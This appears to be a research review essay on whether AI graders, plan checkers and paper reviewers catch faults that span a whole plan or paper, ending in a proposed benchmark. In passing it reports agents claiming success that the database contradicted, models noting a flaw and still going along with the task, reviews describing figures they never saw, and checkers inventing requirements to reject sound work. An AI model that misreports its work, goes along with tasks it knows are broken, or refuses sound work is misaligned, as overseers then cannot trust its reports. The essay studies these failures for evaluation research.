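A plan can meet every condition on its individual steps and still break one that applies to the total. Suppose a traveller will pay at most €130 a night for a hotel and €600 for a five-night stay. Five nights at €125 each meet the nightly limit but cost €625 in total. A checker can catch this by keeping a running total, just as it can catch the drill by keeping track of the power. Similarly, every task in a plan can take a reasonable time and the last one can still finish after the deadline.

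*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of limit in travel and shopping tasks and found that even leading models struggled to plan within them. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) proposes that a model's attention to the total budget fades as a plan gets longer, so the model favours steps that fit the ones around them over a plan that is feasible overall. Both papers study writing plans, not checking them. The plan-checking studies report one error rate for all faults, so the false acceptance rate for budget or deadline faults can't be compared with the rate for faults in single steps.

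### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Most models recommended walking because it is quick and saves fuel. Those reasons are sound, but you can't wash the car if you leave it at home. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only 11 gave the right answer on a single try.

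A model that answers "drive" may not have thought about the car either. It may simply favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore compared pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a person can carry a lamp. They measured *selectivity*:

S = P(cautious answer when needed) − P(cautious answer when not needed)

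The cautious answer is the one that respects the hidden condition, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always gives it gets every question of the first kind right but has a selectivity of zero. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 pairs in July 2026, with these results for four of them:

| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
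| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same people's answers were used to decide which questions to keep. Even so, the best models came close to it. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

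Li and colleagues also tested seven open models with varying distances to the car wash. The right answer is always to drive, but the models favoured driving more as the distance grew, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration among others, when it should have settled the question.

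Slightly newer models still failed often on the 1,145 tasks in Wu, Xue and colleagues' *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). Each task is impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and is surrounded by distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. In another 13.5% and 21.7% of cases, respectively, the models noticed the problem but went along with the task anyway, much as code reviewers sometimes named a defect and still approved the patch.

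These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected tasks that made models fail. Every task was also impossible, so false alarm rates can't be measured from this set. The best models now available are more capable than those tested and may do considerably better.

Instructions can help with the original question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a structured prompt. Inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the same instructions led to 0% correct answers in one set of 20 trials and 30% in another.

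These models were answering questions, not reviewing other models' answers, but Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a grader. On questions where the hidden condition didn't apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the marking scheme named that condition. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the response, all 480 of its verdicts were right. Naming a fault in the marking scheme can therefore lead a grader to report it where it doesn't exist.

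### Grading the steps or only the result

Some graders score each step of an argument, and others look only at the result. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so a grader that looks only at the result will accept the work. One that reads the steps should object to the crossing out.

Grading the steps has the opposite weakness. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, split questions into subtasks and ran automatic checks on each answer. In one case, every answer was present, of the right type and supported by a source, but the answers didn't combine into a correct solution. The checks couldn't detect this because none of them examined how the answers combined.

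Grading by result also requires knowing the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success when the database showed they had failed. AI judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a second set of tasks without such messages, the judges relied on how many actions the agent had taken, and the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Simple statistical classifiers did better on both sets. In Li's study of code judges, by contrast, showing the closing message made no measurable difference, so the effect may depend on whether the judge can examine the work itself.

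*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) allows a rough comparison between grading individual steps and grading final outcomes. The researchers agreed with a model's verdicts on steps in 41 of 50 cases and on outcomes in 43 of 50. The samples are small, but they give no sign that judging the whole task was harder.

### Replaced steps and deleted steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three judges on both wrong steps and missing ones. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a median length of 13 steps. People had marked every step as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from what came before.

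The judges first saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. Then they saw the whole solution and had to find the first bad step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | One step: hits | One step: false alarms | Whole: hits | Whole: false alarms | Whole: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
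| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

When the judges read whole solutions, d′ fell from between 2.1 and 2.7 to between 1.1 and 1.8. That looks like a weakness in judging the whole, but a longer text also offers more chances for a false alarm. If GPT-4.1 wrongly objected to 11.4% of steps independently, it would object somewhere in a sound 13-step solution about

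1 − (1 − 0.114)¹³ ≈ 79%

of the time. Its actual rate of 55% is lower. The judges also tended to point to a step before the real error, which is what one would expect if they often stopped at a false alarm.

For the second part, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps. The judges scored each shortened solution from 0 to 4 for completeness. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores, this time with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

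| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges gave incomplete solutions too much credit. Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, more than half of each judge's scores were 3 or 4. The judges' scores also correlated only weakly with the reference scores, at 0.33 at most.

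No person checked the reference scores, so the exact size of the overestimate is uncertain. GPT-4.1's own scores changed a lot when it was shown what was missing, which suggests that the judges mainly struggled to notice the gaps. Some deletions may have been harmless, since a mathematician can skip routine algebra.

Mittal and Arike conclude that judging completeness is harder than judging whether a step follows, because it requires reasoning about the whole solution. That is plausible, but the two tests used different questions and scales. It would be fairer to ask the same judges whether the step after a deletion follows from the text that remains. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may be stricter.

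### Why a missing step is harder to notice

When a plan omits a step, like the forgotten keys in the moving schedule, the checker has no faulty step to flag. It may also mistakenly treat the missing step as present, as vision-language models did when they reported parts that had been removed from a picture.

A missing step is easier to catch if a later step depends on it. If the lamp plan left out taking down the old lamp, the ceiling wouldn't be clear for drilling, and a checker that kept track of the state would stop there. The plan also leaves out switching the power back on. If the drill is cordless, no later step needs the power, so the plan passes every check unless the goal requires the new lamp to light.

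Finding such a gap requires knowing what any successful plan must include. Planning researchers call a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan a *landmark*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models on eight kinds of planning question, including questions about landmarks. The results fitted a model with two separate abilities:

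P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ turns the difference between each ability and the matching difficulty into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second succeeds 18% of the time.

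The first ability, which covers whether an action is possible, what it changes and whether a given plan works, improved with larger models and more reasoning. The second, which covers landmarks and which states a plan can reach, hardly improved. If this holds for stronger models, they may get better at checking the steps they are shown without getting equally better at noticing missing ones. However, the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues didn't ask any model to find a missing step.

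Asking a model to list what a plan needs has had mixed results. Checking preconditions one by one helped Gemini a great deal in Blocksworld, where the rules state them all. In everyday questions, where a model has to think of the preconditions itself, Li and colleagues found that asking for a list didn't reliably improve selectivity in any of four models. It made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model applied conditions that weren't there.

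## Do AI reviewers notice when a paper's conclusion does not follow from its results?

A research paper's argument is spread over many pages. An abstract might say that a drug shortens colds, while a table ten pages later shows that patients who took it were ill for as long as those who didn't. The claim and the table each look fine alone, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing them. Both are in the paper, so a reviewer who misses the fault had the information needed to find it.

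Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, describe a paper's argument as a hierarchy. A method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. A reviewer needs knowledge of the field to judge the method, but can check the later links mostly by reading the paper carefully.

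### Reviews of papers with a broken argument

Dycke and Gurevych broke these links in 133 papers from AI conferences. GPT-4o mini extracted each paper's argument and wrote up to three faulty versions, each with a different kind of change:

- **Finding:** it turned a correlation into a cause, swapped cause and effect, or dropped a condition.
- **Conclusion:** it added a result that the experiments never produced. One paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed a 7% gain.
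- **Result:** it weakened or reversed a result that a conclusion depended on, for instance by changing a score from 0.907 to 0.807.

Three researchers checked a sample of 92 faulty versions and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but often disagreed about which ones.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals, the faulty versions and versions with harmless changes to spelling, wording or layout. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much each change shifted the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits.

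The reviewers may still have noticed some errors. Their reviews changed a great deal even after harmless edits, which could hide an occasional comment about the planted fault. To show that the measures worked, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that knew about each error, and it produced a clear effect. But it only paraphrased its earlier review and added a comment, so its reviews had much less random variation.

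*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) measured detection more directly on 115 of the faulty papers. It counted an error as detected if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. Its system, also called ProReviewer, uses a small model with 8 billion parameters. The system reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes, which it revises as it finds new evidence. The table compares it with six other automatic reviewers.

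| Reviewer | Altered finding | Altered result | Altered conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2, which ran on a model with 397 billion parameters, is about seven papers. Most of that lead comes from altered findings. The other systems may have missed these because an overstated finding looks like the enthusiasm authors often show for their own work. The test didn't measure how often the reviewers made similar complaints about sound papers.

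ProReviewer identified some of the errors missing from its reviews, but recorded them only in its log. It provides the log with the review, so an editor could still find those errors. In other cases, it overlooked inconsistent numbers or got the direction of causation wrong.

### Asking for errors instead of a review

A model asked for a general review may report fewer errors than it can find, because a review also has to cover originality, clarity and much else. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error. GPT-4 found 7 of the errors when asked to check whether the papers were correct. It did worse when asked only to review them, which fits the earlier evidence that models given a task can fail to report things outside it.

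*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found the same pattern with 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and claims about figures against the figures. Alharbi did not measure false alarms, so the extra detections could partly reflect a greater tendency to flag problems.

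*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both detections and false flags. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citation, numerical, mathematical and general) and were subtle, clear or blatant. Each paper had one clean copy and three faulty ones, and each faulty copy normally contained one error of each type.

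Twelve reviewing systems read the copies, and three AI judges from different companies decided which errors each review had found. A human annotator checked the judges' decisions on one paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges had counted an error as found and the annotator disagreed.

Three of the models reviewed the papers with three different prompts. The first was a single sentence asking for a referee report, the second was a 471-word list naming the four types of error, and the third was a set of detailed instructions about twelve times as long as the list. In the table, "false flags" means the share of a model's objections to clean copies that were clearly wrong.

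| Model | Prompt | Errors found: astrophysics | Errors found: machine learning | False flags: astrophysics | False flags: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short list | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
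| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short list | 52.5% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short list | 20.9% | 48.9% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |

The short list raised detection for every model, but it also raised the share of false flags. The list may help less in real use, where nobody can name the faults in advance. The false-flag figures are shares of objections, not of sound papers, so they can't be used to compute d′.

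Half of all false flags were objections about mathematics. The stronger systems' mathematical objections were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, while their objections about general issues, such as contradictions between parts of a paper, were wrong 3% of the time. The low rate for general issues is encouraging, but the AI judges often disagreed about whether these objections were valid, and ambiguous ones didn't count as false.

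### Errors chosen because a model missed them

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, concentrated on errors that undermine a paper's main claims. They started with 623 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference and planted errors as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 lists the claims that the paper depends on.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds but the text still reads coherently.
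3. A fresh copy of the model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
4. The model lists every passage the error affects. Changing the description of an algorithm, for example, can make a running time stated elsewhere wrong.
5. Another copy, told that one claim has been broken, tries to find the error. If it succeeds, the error is discarded.

Only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained after these steps and the conversion of the altered papers to PDF. The benchmark uses one error per paper from each model's set, 713 in total. People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be real scientific errors.

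Five models then read the papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. To prevent a model from simply highlighting the whole paper, Xi and colleagues also limited the length of each passage. They compared the returned passages with the affected ones using

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed) / (words in the longer passage)

A word change is an insertion, a deletion or a replacement. "Accuracy rises with depth in every model" and "accuracy falls with depth in every model" differ by one word in seven, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Two passages counted as a match if their similarity was above 0.5 or if an AI judge considered them a match. The formula only measures whether a model found the right place, so a model could quote the right passage for the wrong reason and still get credit.

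| Model | Found with first passage | Found within three | Found within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 leads in the last column partly because it returned more passages, typically nine compared with Gemini's four. Someone who checked all of GPT-5's passages would find the planted error in about two out of five papers.

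These scores are low partly because the benchmark keeps only errors that a model has already missed. GPT-5 missed all of its own planted errors during filtering but found 31% of them in the final test. More generous scoring in the final test explains some of the difference, and the rest suggests that a model can catch errors on a second reading that it missed on the first.

Zubeldia and colleagues' higher detection rates don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026. The researchers tested newer models, but they also included typos and simple arithmetic errors, and they didn't remove errors that a model could find.

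### Do reviewers miss contradictions more often than local errors?

Some of Alharbi's errors are visible in one sentence, such as the claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", even though researchers conventionally call a result significant only when p is below 0.05. Others require comparing parts of the paper. With an altered number, the speed-up is 2.5-fold in the abstract but 2.25-fold in the results. With a reversed trend, accuracy gets worse with depth in the text but improves in the tables.

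The table gives detection rates for ordinary reviews of the text without figures.

| Error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value | 67% | 28% |
| Altered number | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

Alharbi also reversed statements about methods and conclusions, for instance by changing a paper to state that a model was trained and tested on the same data. Pixtral did best on p-values, second best on altered numbers, and worse on these reversed statements.

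We would expect this pattern if models checked sentences but not how they fit together. But the errors weren't matched for difficulty, and a p-value of 0.08 beside the word "significantly" is a well-known mistake that may be easier to spot. The 145 errors were spread over eight types, so some groups must be small. Pixtral, one of the two reviewers, also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews mentioned them, although a human check of 63 verdicts agreed with 92% of them.

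Adding the figures made detection worse, even though some errors could be found only by looking at them. It also raised the scores both models gave the papers. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

Zubeldia and colleagues offer a comparison with newer models. The table shows the average detection rate for general issues among the systems that found more than a few errors.

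| Severity | Examples | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | "Affect" for "effect", a changed symbol | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Clear | Methods that don't match the results, evidence that appears nowhere in the paper | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| Blatant | An abstract that contradicts the body, a sweeping claim without support | 69.3% | 80.7% |

Reviewers caught typos more often than mismatches between methods and results, although only the mismatches could invalidate a paper. They did best on blatant errors. In one, the computation a method required grew steeply with the number of signals according to the abstract, but only mildly according to the body.

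So models can catch a contradiction between distant passages, at least when it concerns a central claim. But the comparison is rough, because each percentage is based on only about 15 errors and the blatant group includes exaggerated claims that a reader could question without seeing the rest of the paper.

### What tools added

One of the twelve systems was SKEPTHICAL, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It has separate parts for the four types of error:

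- **Citations:** it downloads cited papers and checks whether they support what the paper says about them.
- **Numbers:** two models extract figures that should agree, such as a column and its total. Python code then checks those that both models extracted.
- **Mathematics:** computer algebra tests whether expressions are equal, and another program checks their units.
- **General issues:** models from three companies read the whole paper, and other models merge their reports.

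Retrieving the cited papers helped the most. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, SKEPTHICAL had no advantage, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature in training.

Running code helped Claude Code find numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. With the detailed instructions, it found 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical ones, while the same model without tools found 79% and 55%. Running code brought no significant gain on machine learning papers, which had fewer equations. When the prompt was a single sentence, Claude Code ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers, so access to tools wasn't enough by itself.

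Computer algebra seems to have helped little in finding errors. SKEPTHICAL's astrophysics reviews identified 31 of the planted mathematical errors, but its mathematics section identified only 7 of those. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others. An algebra program can confirm that each line of a derivation follows from the one before, but it can't detect that the derivation began with the wrong equation.

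None of these tools can determine whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence. SKEPTHICAL found 82% of the general issues in astrophysics and 84% in machine learning, and the part designed to find them uses only language models.

SKEPTHICAL's total detection rate was 1.7 percentage points above that of GPT-5.5 with the short list in astrophysics and 0.6 points above it in machine learning, but neither difference was significant. A much smaller share of SKEPTHICAL's objections were false, at 2.8% and 4.0%, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% for GPT-5.5. However, Zubeldia and colleagues used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which probably favoured their system.

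### Errors that authors made themselves

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors already in published papers. One copy of GPT-5 searched each paper for objective mistakes, and another removed flags that seemed wrong. Across 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, the system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of these papers and confirmed 263 as mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. Many of the incorrect flags came from software that misread the PDF, for instance by dropping a square root.

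Some of the confirmed mistakes were contradictions between distant parts of a paper. One paper gave the number of steps run of an optimisation method as 500 on page 5 but 1,000 in a table on page 10. In another, one invalid step in a probability argument undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

But more than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas, and the instructions excluded judgements about experimental design. The precision figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would recognise that a properly run experiment doesn't support its conclusion. It also covers only papers in which the system flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision could differ in other papers.

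Precision doesn't show how many mistakes the system missed, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a published paper. To estimate the miss rate, Bianchi and colleagues had to plant errors themselves. They put 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true number of mistakes per paper would be about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

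This is only a rough estimate, because real mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Planting errors also lets researchers compare two versions of a paper that differ only in the error, and vary the error's type and severity. But a planted contradiction may be unusually easy to find, because the correct statement often remains elsewhere in the paper. Authors who misread their own results will probably write the abstract, discussion and captions to match the misreading, so the only sign of the error may be a table that contradicts the text.

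Real errors show which mistakes authors make and whether an AI reviewer's objections are worth reading, but collecting them is slow. Xi and colleagues note that authors' explanations for withdrawing a paper often don't identify the exact error, and that public criticism of a paper can itself be mistaken. One team labelled 91 real errors by hand in 83 papers.

Errors already in the papers also complicate tests that plant new ones. Bianchi and colleagues' system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the published papers, so the original papers that the other studies treat as sound probably contain mistakes too. In FLAWS, a model gets no credit for using one of its ten passages to report a mistake that was already in the paper.

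## How could a benchmark measure this failure?

Suppose a checker catches 90% of the local faults in a test and only 60% of the global ones. A weakness at catching global faults would explain these scores, but problems with the test would explain them just as well. The global faults may have been subtler than the local ones, or hidden in longer texts. They may have been less clearly wrong, so that a sensible checker could let them pass. Some may have been mislabelled and not been faults at all.

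Wrong labels can make models appear to have a weakness they don't have. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review short modules of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Most models missed 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, which seemed to be a blind spot. All of those misses came from three modules that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled delays. Nine of the 12 models caught all of that generator's remaining bugs.

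A benchmark for global faults would have to rule out all of these explanations at once. The design proposed below takes its parts from published studies, none of which combines them.

### Four versions of every item

The core of the design comes from research on scenes. Võ and Henderson showed the same kitchen with either a pot or a printer, placed on the stove or floating above it. Text can combine two kinds of error in the same way. Suppose a haulage company allows at most 10 hours for any leg of a delivery and at most 24 hours for the whole delivery. A plan with three legs then has four versions, because it can meet or break each limit independently.

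| Version | Hours per leg | Longest leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7, 8, 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Global fault only | 9, 8, 9 | 9 | 26 |
| Local fault only | 12, 5, 6 | 12 | 23 |
| Both faults | 12, 8, 6 | 12 | 26 |

A checker that only compares each leg with the 10-hour limit will approve the plan with legs of 9, 8 and 9 hours. It has to add the legs to see that the delivery takes 26 hours, which exceeds the 24-hour limit. The plan must not state the total, because "26 hours" beside that limit would be a local fault.

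All four versions have three legs and nearly the same wording, so length can't explain a difference in scores. Each fault also exceeds its limit by two hours. But two hours is a larger share of the 10-hour limit than of the 24-hour limit, so the local fault may still be more obvious.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, offer a way to control this. They gave models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, and set each load or speed at a chosen distance from the point of collapse or bursting. They measured the distance as

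m = d/c − 1

where d is the stated value and c is the limit. For the 12-hour leg, m is 12/10 − 1 = 0.20, and for the 26-hour total it is 26/24 − 1 ≈ 0.08. Three legs of 9.6 hours would take 28.8 hours, which brings the global fault up to 0.20 as well. A benchmark could include several distances and compare the two kinds of fault at each. It would then be less likely that checkers catch nearly everything, which would leave no room for a difference to show.

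A benchmark of a hundred delivery plans would mostly test addition. The items should also include contradictions, parts that don't fit the situation, plans that defeat their own goal, and omissions. The schedule for moving house, for instance, could have a wrong date for the van, no step for collecting the keys, both errors or neither.

### Scoring the two faults

The checker should see each version in a fresh conversation, so that it can't compare a faulty plan with the sound version. Mahmud's reviewers likewise saw only one module of each pair. The checker should also name every fault it finds, because it can correctly reject a plan for the wrong reason. One of Mahmud's models, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the defect in only 41%.

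Suppose a checker reads 100 items in all four versions. These results are invented.

| Version | Reports a local fault | Reports a global fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 5 |
| Local fault only | 90 | 5 |
| Global fault only | 5 | 60 |
| Both faults | 90 | 40 |

To find d′ for each fault, take the hit rate from the version with only that fault and the false alarm rate from the sound version:

- **Local:** z(0.90) − z(0.05) ≈ 1.28 + 1.65 = 2.93
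- **Global:** z(0.60) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.25 + 1.65 = 1.90

The gap is 1.03 in favour of local faults. The version with both faults tests whether a local fault distracts the checker from a global one. The d′ for the global fault is z(0.40) − z(0.05) ≈ 1.39 when a local fault is present and 1.90 when it is absent. This checker apparently tends to stop looking once it has found a fault.

The gap could still be luck. One way to check is an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items where the checker caught one fault and missed the other. Suppose the checker caught both faults in 54 items, neither in four, only the local fault in 36 and only the global fault in six. If the two kinds of fault were equally hard to catch, each of the 42 items with only one fault caught would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would happen about three times in a million. Mahmud used this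 test for paired results, as did Yang and Wang.

The McNemar test compares only hit rates, which is enough here because the false alarm rates are equal. If they differ, a bootstrap can test the gap in d′ directly. A program draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all four versions of each item together. It then recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, luck is a poor explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also resamples whole items, because a model's answers about different versions of one item are not independent.

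A hit rate of 100% makes d′ infinite, so Chen and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a hit and one trial, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5/101, or about 0.995. The simple formula for d′ also assumes that the checker's suspicion varies as much among sound items as among faulty ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the case where this assumption fails. The checker could therefore also give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for each kind of fault, so that the benchmark can report AUROC alongside d′.

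Accuracy would be a poor substitute for either d′ or the criterion c. Chen and colleagues had five AI overseers judge restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements, and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. As these claims became more elaborate, the overseers' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, although d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The overseers could tell good recommendations from bad ones as well as before, but they rejected more of both, a change that c measures.

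### Ruling out shortcuts

In the delivery plans, a 12-hour leg always means the plan is faulty, so a checker could score well just by objecting to the number 12. Other items should have a limit of 14 hours per leg, which makes 12 hours normal. Some sound plans should also contain 9-hour legs. SCEGRAM's photographers similarly showed the same cup in a bathroom, where it was odd, and in a kitchen, where it was ordinary.

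Yang and Wang tested whether such precautions had worked by measuring how well the stated load or speed alone predicted which problems were impossible. The AUROC was 0.48 to 0.57, close to chance. In 30 pairs of problems from their earlier study, the AUROC was 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have spotted nearly all of those impossible problems without knowing any mechanics. Anyone building the benchmark could run the same test on word counts, the largest number in a plan, and other superficial features.

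People would see each fault already marked and rate how obvious and how serious it is, much as Biederman's judges rated obviousness. The main analysis would then compare local and global faults with similar ratings.

Having AI models do the rating would be much cheaper, but it could make the benchmark less reliable. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of sentences, one supposedly more acceptable than the other. Among the English pairs, three AI validators that chose the more acceptable sentence found only 9% to 20% of those whose labels people didn't support, while a single human judge found 47%.

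The validators also flagged pairs whose labels people did support, and these mistakes were worse for a benchmark. Among such pairs in English and French, Tang and Qu found that language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main AI validator flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. An AI validator may therefore remove the items that AI checkers get wrong, which would hide the blind spots the benchmark is meant to measure.

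The sound items should include some that look wrong. Legs of 10, 4 and 10 hours are an odd way to organise a delivery, but they stay within both limits. Without such items, a checker that objects to anything unusual would score too well. Mahmud's results suggest that checkers do reject sound work. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. They often misapplied the rules of the language, invented requirements that the specification didn't contain, or objected to legal constructions.

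### Asking in three ways

A checker may miss a fault because it can't recognise it, because it doesn't find it, or because its instructions point elsewhere. Shin's experiments with open and narrow instructions showed how much the last of these can matter. The benchmark should therefore present the same items with three different instructions:

- **Open:** "Is anything wrong with this plan?"
- **List:** the same question with a list of faults to look for, which leaves out the fault in some items.
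- **Pointer:** "Does the whole delivery keep within 24 hours?"

The pattern of misses then suggests a cause.

| Open | List | Pointer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Miss | Miss | The checker lacks the knowledge or skill |
| Miss | Miss | Catch | It can judge the fault but doesn't find it |
| Miss | Catch | Catch | It has to know what to look for |
| Catch | Miss | Catch | The list may have drawn it away from a fault not listed |

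Each instruction also has to be tested on the sound plans, because a list can make a checker more likely to object whether or not a plan is faulty. The pointer has to direct the checker to local faults ("Does the first leg keep within 10 hours?") just as effectively as to global ones, or the benchmark can't fairly compare how well the checker catches each kind.

Yang and Wang's results show that a model can miss a flaw it is able to detect when pointed to it. Claude Opus 5 had to solve 40 new problems about impossible beams and disks, and to answer "cannot solve" if any requested quantity had no valid value. It accepted 21 of them as solved. When asked only whether the stated load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms on 40 possible designs. In ten of the 21 accepted answers, it had written that the load or speed was over the limit.

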